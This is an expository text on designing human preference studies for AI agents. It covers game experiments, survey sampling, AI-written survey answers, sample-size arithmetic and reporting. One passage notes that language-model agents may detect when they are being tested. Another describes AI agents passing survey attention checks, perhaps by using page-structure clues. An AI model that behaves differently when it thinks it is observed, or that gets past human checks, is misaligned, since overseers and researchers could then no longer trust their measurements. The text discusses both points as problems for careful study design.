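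A model based on scores, stolen targets and crossed paths predicted 62% of choices, and one based on the ratings predicted 84% with few targets and 81% with many. Some of the rating questions, such as whether the agent was fun to play with, are close to asking people which agent they prefer. Judging by the choice shares for each pair of agents, always predicting the more popular agent would be right about 70% of the time (a slight overestimate, because the same answers are used to make and check the predictions). The game measurements therefore did not capture some differences between the agents that affected people's choices. One may be whether an agent kept to another part of the arena, which a table could include.

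### Predicting ratings from games without people

Testing every new agent with human players is expensive. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tried to predict people's opinions of agents from games the agents had played with each other. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own and may give each other only a few hints. Players try to play cards in the right order, for a maximum team score of 25.

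The researchers ran 125 games for each pairing of agents and computed metrics from them. Then 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another, and rated the teamwork. To give them a reason to care about the score, the researchers paid them an extra dollar for each point of their average.

The table shows how some of the metrics correlated with the ratings, leaving out an agent that played at random.

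| Metric | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Link between the agent's action and its partner's next one | 0.33 |
| Variety of the agent's actions | 0.30 |
| Score with agents trained by the same method | 0.23 |
| Score with the human participants | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.05 (not significant) |
| How often it discards a card it knows is playable | −0.20 |

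The strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 11% of the variation in ratings, and the score with human participants accounts for 4%. The order of the metrics is also uncertain because only seven agents remained. Each metric from the agent-only games therefore has at most seven different values, and one unusual agent could change the ranking. The metrics were also used to predict ratings, not which agent people would choose.

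Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding playable cards one percentage point more often lowers the rating by 9 points, about a quarter of the scale. But none of the seven agents did this on more than about 0.5% of its moves in the agent-only games, so a one-point increase is well outside the range of the data.

Participants could also press a button to flag a partner's move as questionable. Of the agent's card plays that they flagged, 43% involved a card the agent knew was unplayable. Agents rarely made such plays in games with each other. A few obvious mistakes may therefore affect people's opinions more than an average would suggest, as a few crashes could in the delivery game.

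### An agent that led on score and preference

Players' preferences sometimes match the score. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, tested PIP, a new agent that estimates where its partner is and what they will do next when they are out of sight. In a cooking game, 66 people prepared burritos for two minutes with each of three agents, in random order. They could see only the area around their character, and the screen showed the current score.

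| | PIP | GOAT | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team score | 476 | 370 | 356 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 72.7% | 12.1% | 15.2% |
| Predictability (1 to 7) | 4.83 | 3.11 | 3.33 |
| Overall rating (1 to 7) | 5.27 | 3.18 | 3.45 |

PIP led on every measure, including ratings of adaptability and of how well its role complemented the participant's. Participants could have liked its predictability and barely noticed the points, so this doesn't show that they preferred it because of its score. GOAT scored slightly higher than GAMMA but received lower ratings in all six survey categories. Their scores were too close for this difference to mean much. A better test would be whether participants who scored unusually badly with PIP still ranked it first.

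### Opponents that people beat but still found challenging

Players like opponents for different reasons. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026), 15 people played a shooting game in which teams of two fight to hold a marked zone for eight seconds. They faced three kinds of AI team. The first followed hand-written rules, the second used a single policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the third used a language model to switch each agent between four trained skills, such as fighting and retreating.

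| | Language model with skills | Hand-written rules | Single trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes won against people | 25.6% | 13.3% | 1.1% |
| Participants who found it most like competent humans | 9 | 1 | 5 |

The language-model team had the highest average ratings for skill, coordination, enjoyment and human-likeness. It tied with the single trained policy on challenge, even though that policy won only one of its 90 episodes against people. The rule-based team won 12 episodes and received the lowest rating on every question.

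The participants' comments help explain this. Several wrote that the single-policy team kept its distance, jumped about and shot accurately but rarely entered the zone, which made it hard to fight yet easy to beat. In matches between AI teams, its agents eliminated about two opponents for each time they were eliminated, compared with 0.4 for the rule-based team. The single policy would therefore rank lowest by wins but highest by eliminations.

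Results between AI teams also predicted results against people poorly. The rule-based team won 51.5% of its 1,000 matches against the language-model team and lost 46.4%, but it won only about half as often against people.

People interpreted the same behaviour in different ways. One participant thought fetching health packs made the language-model team seem more human, while another thought the rule-based team's repeated retreats to fetch them revealed that it was AI. Some thought jumping looked human, and others found it erratic. Counting these behaviours wouldn't show how a player would interpret them.

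With 15 participants, these results are only suggestive. Hösch and colleagues report $p=0.027$ for the human-likeness choices, but a standard chi-square test on the counts of 9, 5 and 1 gives 0.041. No team's average rating for human-likeness reached the midpoint of the scale. The final question asked which team seemed most like competent humans, which may not be the team people would prefer to play against.

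### When the score predicts the preference

These studies suggest that an agent's score is a good guide to players' preferences when the player and agent share the score, the gap between agents is large, and the best agent doesn't spoil the game for its partner. The cooking game met all three conditions. The score is a worse guide when an agent earns points by taking them from the player, as in Coins, or by taking over the player's part of the work. It also helps less when agents score about the same, because preferences then depend on other differences. When the agent is the player's opponent, a higher score means more defeats for the player, so there is little reason to expect players to prefer the strongest agent.

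Suppose a person and an agent deliver parcels in the same town. Agent E delivers 9 parcels per episode and leaves 3 for its partner, while Agent F delivers 6 and leaves 5. Someone who reads only the team totals, 12 and 11, will probably choose E, but a partner who keeps arriving at addresses E has already served may prefer F. The table could show how many parcels each partner delivered and how often the agent took one that the person was on the way to deliver. The researcher has to record episodes with human partners to fill in those rows.

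### Readers and players answer different questions

Even with these rows, a reader is an observer who has to imagine how annoying it would be to lose a parcel to the agent, while a player has felt it as the agent's partner. Neither judgement is more correct in general. If the agent will deliver parcels on its own, it will affect customers and other road users, so an observer's view may be more relevant. If it will be a teammate in a game, the researcher needs to know what players prefer.

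The two groups also see different amounts of evidence. About half of the people who played only three episodes with the original agent A would never see a crash. If these players liked A more than readers did, the reason might be luck rather than their role as partners.

A researcher could test whether readers' answers predict players' choices as follows:

1. Record five or six agents with human partners, and make a table for each agent.
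2. Show pairs of tables to one group and ask which agent they would rather play with.
3. Let a second group play with both agents in a pair, without seeing the tables, and then choose one as their partner for a final paid episode.
4. For each pair, predict that players will choose the agent most readers preferred, and count how many players do.

The result should be judged against the best accuracy possible, which is below 100% because players disagree with each other. If they split 70 to 30 on every pair, a prediction that is the same for everyone can be right at most 70% of the time. If the readers' majority matched the players' on eight pairs out of ten, the tables would correctly predict $0.8\times70\%+0.2\times30\%=62\%$ of choices, which is well above the 50% from guessing and not far below the 70% maximum. The researcher should also check whether the tables do better than predicting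 that players will choose the agent with the higher score.

Predictions for individuals could be more than 70% accurate. This would require the same people to read the tables, play later and then choose a partner. Reading the tables might affect what they notice during play, so a random half of the participants should skip them.

Two more groups would help explain any disagreement between players and people who read the tables. One would read tables covering only the episodes a particular player experienced, so that reader and player judge the same episodes. The other would watch recordings of those episodes without playing. If the watchers agreed with the players but the readers didn't, the tables would probably be missing something visible in the recordings. If the watchers agreed with the readers, the disagreement would more likely come from having played.

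If players earn money for points in the final episode, they may choose a partner they dislike because it scores well. Paying half of them a fixed amount instead would show how much this affects their choices. The choice has consequences for both groups, because players have to play with the agent they pick.

Of the studies described here, the Hanabi experiment comes closest to this test, because it related metrics from recorded games to the opinions of people who later played with the same agents. But a statistical model, rather than people reading tables, made the predictions, and it predicted ratings rather than which partner people would choose.

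## Survey research on who answers and how far results carry

If 60% of the participants in a study prefer agent B, that figure may not hold for other people or for recordings the participants didn't see. Survey researchers have worked on such problems for decades, and D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that AI companies should learn from them. Companies that collect preferences to train chatbots are running a survey, because they choose people, ask them questions and combine the answers. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short of survey standards on *construct validity* (whether a question measures what the researcher thinks it measures) and on how the population is defined. They also criticise how companies combine and interpret the answers. All of these problems also arise in studies that compare finished agents.

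### Who ends up in the sample

Many of the online studies described so far recruited paid workers, who may differ from an agent's future users. Suppose 60% of regular players prefer the fast but crash-prone agent A, and only 35% of other people do. If one in five participants is a regular player, 40% of the sample will prefer A. But if only regular players will use the agent, the right figure is 60%. The researcher can ask participants how often they play and weight the answers to match the intended audience, provided the sample includes enough regular players.

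Comprehension checks also change who is in the sample. In their experiment on question wording, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 33 of 60 recruits. They had planned on ten people per group but settled for nine because they couldn't find a tenth person who passed in one group. Suppose 16 of the 27 people who stay in such a study prefer B, which is 59%. If only 13 of the 33 people removed would have chosen B, the share preferring B among all 60 would be 48%.

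Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set the pass mark after looking at a histogram of the scores, which leaves room for judgement. Like Knox and colleagues, they removed anyone who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. This rule made sense in their experiment because participants had learned that hitting a sheep was the worst possible outcome, but in a study of what people want, a similar rule would remove people who disagree with the researcher.

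Whether to exclude someone depends on why the researcher is asking. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes judgements that extend the designers' own views, judgements that serve as evidence about some fact, and judgements that carry authority of their own. Someone who misreads the table gives poor evidence about which agent delivered more parcels. But if the study is meant to give future users a say, misreading the table doesn't disqualify a user, and the researcher should fix the table before removing the person.

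### People who have no preference

Some participants will pick a batch without preferring either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* calls such answers *non-attitudes* and traces the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that when many people were asked the same political question again months later, their answers were close to random. In the paper's analysis of ratings of how harmful prompts are, leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts and moved the average rating by about 13 points out of 100.

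This shows that inconsistent raters lean in a particular direction, so their answers don't cancel out. It doesn't show that the remaining raters are closer to the truth, since they may just be a different kind of person. Consistency checks also miss people who misunderstand the question in the same way every time.

A batch study can estimate how many people are guessing without excluding anyone. The researcher shows participants the same pair of batches twice, some minutes apart, with the sides swapped. People who guess will contradict themselves about half the time. Suppose 15% of participants contradict themselves, and B's overall share is 57%. Then about 30% are guessing, and half of them pick B, which accounts for 15 of the 57 points. The other 42 points come from the 70% who have a preference, so B's share among them is $42/70=60\%$. The estimate of guessing will be too low if people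 remember their first answer and repeat it.

### Answering as a teacher

People may also answer differently if they think an AI system will learn from their answers. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. About half had read that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

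People who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did ($p=0.01$), but the groups did not differ on offers of $4 to $6. Rejecting a low offer cost at most 15 cents, because the bonus was 5% of the result of one randomly chosen round. In a second experiment, people behaved the same way even when only others would encounter the AI.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same pattern. People who had trained the AI also kept rejecting unfair offers when they played again, although they knew their answers would no longer train an AI.

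These participants may not have been trying to teach the AI anything. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told participants that the AI would learn how to respond to proposals in a later session, in some cases proposals from the participants themselves. Accepting low offers could have taught it to accept low offers from them, which would have earned them more money. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests they were following intuition. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences.

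In a batch study, someone who would rather play with A might choose B in the hope that A will learn not to crash. This is another reason to tell participants that finished agents won't learn any more. To test whether people answer differently when they think their answers will be used for training, a researcher can tell a random half of the participants that the answers will train a future agent, if that is true, and compare the two halves. The effect can persist, so people who do both versions shouldn't do the training version first.

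### Answers that a language model wrote

Online participants can copy a question into a chatbot, or leave the whole survey to an AI agent that operates a web browser. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, describes an AI agent that passed nearly every attention check, the trick questions researchers use to catch careless participants. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) tested agents on a broader range of checks in web surveys and found that different models fail different kinds of checks. It also suggests that agents may pass some checks by using clues in how the web page is built.

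Those tests show what AI agents can do, but not how often participants use AI. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched workers' records on a research platform to ChatGPT histories they had agreed to share. Of these workers, 68% had used AI help at least once, but only 1% of their 712,930 submissions were AI-assisted. The 5% of workers who used AI most often produced 64% of the assisted submissions. The share of submissions that were assisted had not detectably risen in more than three years. The true rate could be higher, since workers who cheat often may be less willing to share their histories, and people can use other chatbots.

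Signs of AI help in survey responses are much more common on some platforms than on others. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys with 250 participants in total and found these signs in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. None of the participants used an agent that operates a browser.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply to Westwood that warnings of an existential threat are overstated. One of these researchers works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports similar ties behind a study that found little sign of chatbots in survey data, though an outside researcher called the study rigorous. On current evidence, a batch study on a good platform is likely to get some AI-written answers, but probably not enough to change the main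 result.

Participants' written reasons are more vulnerable to AI-written answers than their choices are. Suppose a chatbot answers for 20 of 200 participants, always picks B and always mentions injuries to pedestrians. If the other 180 people are evenly split, B's share rises from 50% to 55%. If 27 of those 180 mention injuries, the share of reasons mentioning them rises from 15% to 23.5%. With two AI-written answers instead of 20, B's share would be 50.5%.

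Simulations in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* suggest that AI-written answers are more alike and more positive than people's own. Participants' reasons could therefore be clear, agree with each other and be easy to code partly because a chatbot wrote them. Some researchers deliberately replace participants with language models. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that these synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

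No single defence against participants using AI works well. Xu and Malkin found that measures such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste could reduce its use but didn't necessarily improve the data. Guntuku found that workers who used AI were almost always paid, even when the study prohibited it. Half of the AI-assisted submissions involved answers such as multiple-choice selections, which the platform's AI detector doesn't cover. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 researchers who had noticed AI use in their own studies most often cited an AI-like writing style as the sign, which is a subjective judgement.

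Poor English is not a reliable sign of a bot. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (Association for Psychological Science) reports that many apparent bots were people in other countries who answered surveys for money and spoke little English. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data, but that no one method does it reliably.

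Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which show whether someone typed an answer or pasted it. A batch study could combine this with a small supervised group, whose reasons are certainly their own. If a category of reason is common online but rare in the supervised group, the researcher should recheck the online answers.

### How many people and how many batches

Suppose 60% of the population prefers B, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of showing that the share differs from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. For a true share $p$, the number of independent answers needed is about

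$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2,$$

which comes to 194 for $p=0.6$. A 70% preference needs only 47 answers, and a 55% preference needs 783.

Mistakes raise the number of answers a study needs. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) cites an earlier study in which people's comparisons of agent behaviour were wrong 12% to 37% of the time. If a fifth of participants press the wrong button or misread the table, a true preference of 60% shows up as $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.2=56\%$, which takes 543 answers to detect.

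The formula also assumes independent answers, but several answers from one person are rarely independent. If each person gives $m$ answers with correlation $\rho$ between them, those answers are equivalent to only $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With ten answers each and a correlation of 0.3, a person contributes the equivalent of 2.7 independent answers. The study then needs 72 people to reach the equivalent of 194 independent answers, rather than the 20 it would need if every answer were independent.

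More participants can't make up for too few recordings. With 20 episodes of each delivery agent, A has a 21% chance of having the higher average. If everyone judges by the average and sees the same 20 episodes of each agent, there is a 21% chance that the whole sample prefers A, no matter how many people are in it. If each participant sees a fresh set, about 79% will prefer B.

Fresh batches are enough for a claim about two finished agents, but not about the methods that trained them, because training also involves chance and the same method can produce a good agent in one run and a poor one in another. Suppose that, on average over many training runs, 60% of people prefer agents from the new method to agents from the old one, and that this share varies between pairs of agents with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The table shows the standard error, which is roughly how far the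 study's estimate will typically be from 60%.

| Pairs of trained agents | People per pair | Total people | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 3.7 |

Two hundred people who each judge ten pairs of agents give a far better estimate than a thousand people who each judge one pair. The researcher also needs to include the bad runs. Chhan and colleagues trained each of their methods ten times but left out the two best and two worst runs before averaging. This makes the averages steadier, but it can hide the fact that a method sometimes fails completely.

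### Majorities that go in a circle

Chance alone can make single-pair comparisons of three agents go in a circle, as with agents X, Y and Z earlier. Disagreement between people can do the same, even when everyone sees full batches. Adding a third agent, G, to the delivery game gives this table:

| In 100 episodes | Agent A | Agent B | Agent G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels in each finished episode | 9 | 8 | 7 |
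| Crashed | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Damage to a parked car | 3 | 30 | 0 |

Of 100 participants, 40 look mainly at parcels and rank the agents A, B, G. Another 30 look mainly at crashes and rank them B, G, A. The last 30 look mainly at damage to parked cars and rank them G, A, B. A then beats B by 70 votes to 30, B beats G by 70 to 30, and G beats A by 60 to 40.

Each participant's preferences are consistent, so better questions or more careful participants wouldn't remove the cycle. A Bradley-Terry ranking of these votes would put A first, B second and G last, although 60% of participants prefer G to A. In a knockout, the winner depends on which pair is compared first. G wins if the first pair is A and B, and A wins if it is B and G. A study of many agents should therefore publish the votes for every pair as well as the ranking.

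Pooling answers also hides disagreement among participants when they compare only two agents. A 50–50 split could mean that nobody cares much, or that half the participants would refuse to use A and the other half would refuse to use B. A follow-up question about how strongly people feel would distinguish the two cases, and reporting results by group would show who disagrees.

Training an agent on pooled preferences can leave some people worse off. Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, trained a simulated robot to satisfy the preferences of two simulated judges. Both rewarded short routes, but only one penalised driving through grey areas on the map. The table shows how much each training method improved each judge's reward and an equal mixture of the two, in standard deviations of the original policy's reward.

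| Method | First judge | Second judge | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward function | 0.84 | −0.40 | 0.55 |
| SPO, which learns from pairwise preferences | 1.80 | −0.22 | 1.77 |
| SDPO, the new method | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.09 |

SPO looks best on the mixture, but it left the second judge worse off. SDPO makes one kind of behaviour more common and another less common only when no judge would object, so both judges gained, though the first gained less. A batch study can apply the same idea without training by checking whether any sizeable group of participants prefers the agent that the majority rejected.

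Weighting people by their apparent reliability can make pooling worse. Chhan and colleagues give more weight to people whose answers usually agree with everyone else's. In simulations, this usually trained better agents than a majority vote, especially when some people made many more mistakes than others. But the method assumes that most people share one goal. Someone who consistently disagrees because they care about parked cars will get little or even negative weight. In a preference study, it is better to use the weights to find such minorities, as Chhan and colleagues also do.

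### From survey answers to real choices

Choosing an agent in a survey usually has no consequences. The best evidence that such choices can still match real ones comes from Switzerland, where some towns used to vote on whether to grant citizenship to individual foreign residents. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior*, asked people from the same population about invented applicants. They then compared how much each characteristic, such as country of origin, affected the answers with how much it had affected the earlier votes.

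Of the formats tested, a table with two applicants side by side came closest to the real votes. Its estimates were within 2 percentage points of the effects in those votes, on average. A sample of students matched the votes less well, which is another reason to recruit the people the study is about.

This is encouraging for batch comparisons, because comparing two applicants in a table is much like comparing two agents in one. But the survey closely copied the real decision, since the Swiss voters had also read a list of facts and marked a ballot in private. A table of metrics should therefore be better at predicting which agent people would pick from a product page than which one they would want to keep as a partner after playing with it.

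Survey answers can be a poor guide to what people do when the real situation feels very different from the survey. For *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets told people that five mice were about to get an electric shock, and that they could press a button to shock a single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but participants didn't know that. People who only imagined the situation were twice as likely not to press the button as people who faced it. Among those who faced it, answers to other written dilemmas didn't predict whether they pressed the button.

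The Moral Machine, an online game about driverless cars, shows the same difficulties on a huge scale. Players see a car whose brakes have failed and choose which of two groups it will kill. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Most players were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and the size of the sample does not correct for this skew.

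Critics objected that the game forced people to choose. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) added the option of treating both sides equally, and most people took it when the potential victims differed in features such as sex or social status. Forced choices can make weak preferences look important. If 10% of people want cars to spare women, and the other 90% want equal treatment but pick the woman 55% of the time when they have to choose, about 60% of choices will favour women.

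A "no preference" option usually reflects the real situation in a batch study better than a forced choice does, because a company can release neither agent or let each user pick one. Forcing the choice makes more sense when the question is about a car that can't stop, since the car will hit someone. People with no preference can also show it in a forced choice by choosing each side about equally often.

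Answers like these are also doubtful predictors of conduct. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), an earlier set of surveys by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, and wanted others to buy them, but would rather ride in a car that protected its passengers. Someone could similarly approve of the cautious agent B for everyone else's deliveries but choose the fast agent A for their own, so the question needs to specify who will use the agent.

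### From the game to the world

Even if participants choose as they would in real life, the agent may behave differently outside the game. Sometimes the only difference is how often each condition occurs. Suppose an agent crashes in 1% of episodes in light traffic and 12% in heavy traffic. In a game where a tenth of the episodes have heavy traffic, its crash rate is 2.1%. In a town where half the trips have heavy traffic, it would be 6.5%. If researchers report the metrics for each condition, readers can reweight them for their own town. But reweighting can't account for conditions that never occur in the game, such as ice.

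Agents built on large language models add another problem because they may detect that they are being tested. Some of the most capable models of 2026 have produced text saying they suspected this. Such suspicion may not change a model's behaviour, but a batch recorded entirely in tests can't show whether it does.

The small policies in most of the game studies above can't form suspicions of this kind. For an agent that can, the researcher should record some episodes in ordinary use and check whether their metrics match those from the game. If they don't, participants should see the batch from ordinary use.

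### What a study should report

Readers can judge many of these problems if researchers publish the details, but researchers often don't. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open language model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Even careful researchers can lose information. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues can't say how many people they excluded from their experiment with displayed scores, because a data management error destroyed the records.

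For a study that compares two ways of training delivery agents, the main entries might look like this:

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Sampling rule for people | Adults in the UK who play video games every week, recruited on Prolific until 150 had finished in each group |
| Sampling rule for behaviour | Ten training runs per method, all included, with 100 episodes per agent on the same 100 seeds |
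| Metrics shown and left out | Three of the twelve metrics computed. Fuel use left out because nobody in the pilot mentioned it |
| Question and instructions | "Overall, which batch do you prefer?", with "no preference" and "can't tell". Participants read that the agents would not learn from their answers |
| Exclusions | 14 people in one group and 16 in the other, for failing a question about the table. B's share was 61% without them and 59% with them |

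The researcher should *preregister* most of this, which means posting it with a date on a public site before collecting any answers. Otherwise the results can influence the researcher's choices. In the original delivery game, a researcher who has seen the numbers can steer participants towards A by showing medians or towards B by showing means. Choosing a pass mark after the answers are in can also bias the result. Researchers can still change the plan later if they say what they changed and why.

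*For Me or Against Me?*, a set of experiments on how people react to decisions made by AI, includes a good example of such a record. Before the fifth experiment, the researchers calculated that they needed 610 people for a 90% chance of detecting the main effect. They recruited 1,208 to allow for an extra condition and exclusions, then removed 116 who couldn't summarise the scenario accurately or failed a check on what they had read. That left 1,092 people, and the paper lists which parts of the world they came from.
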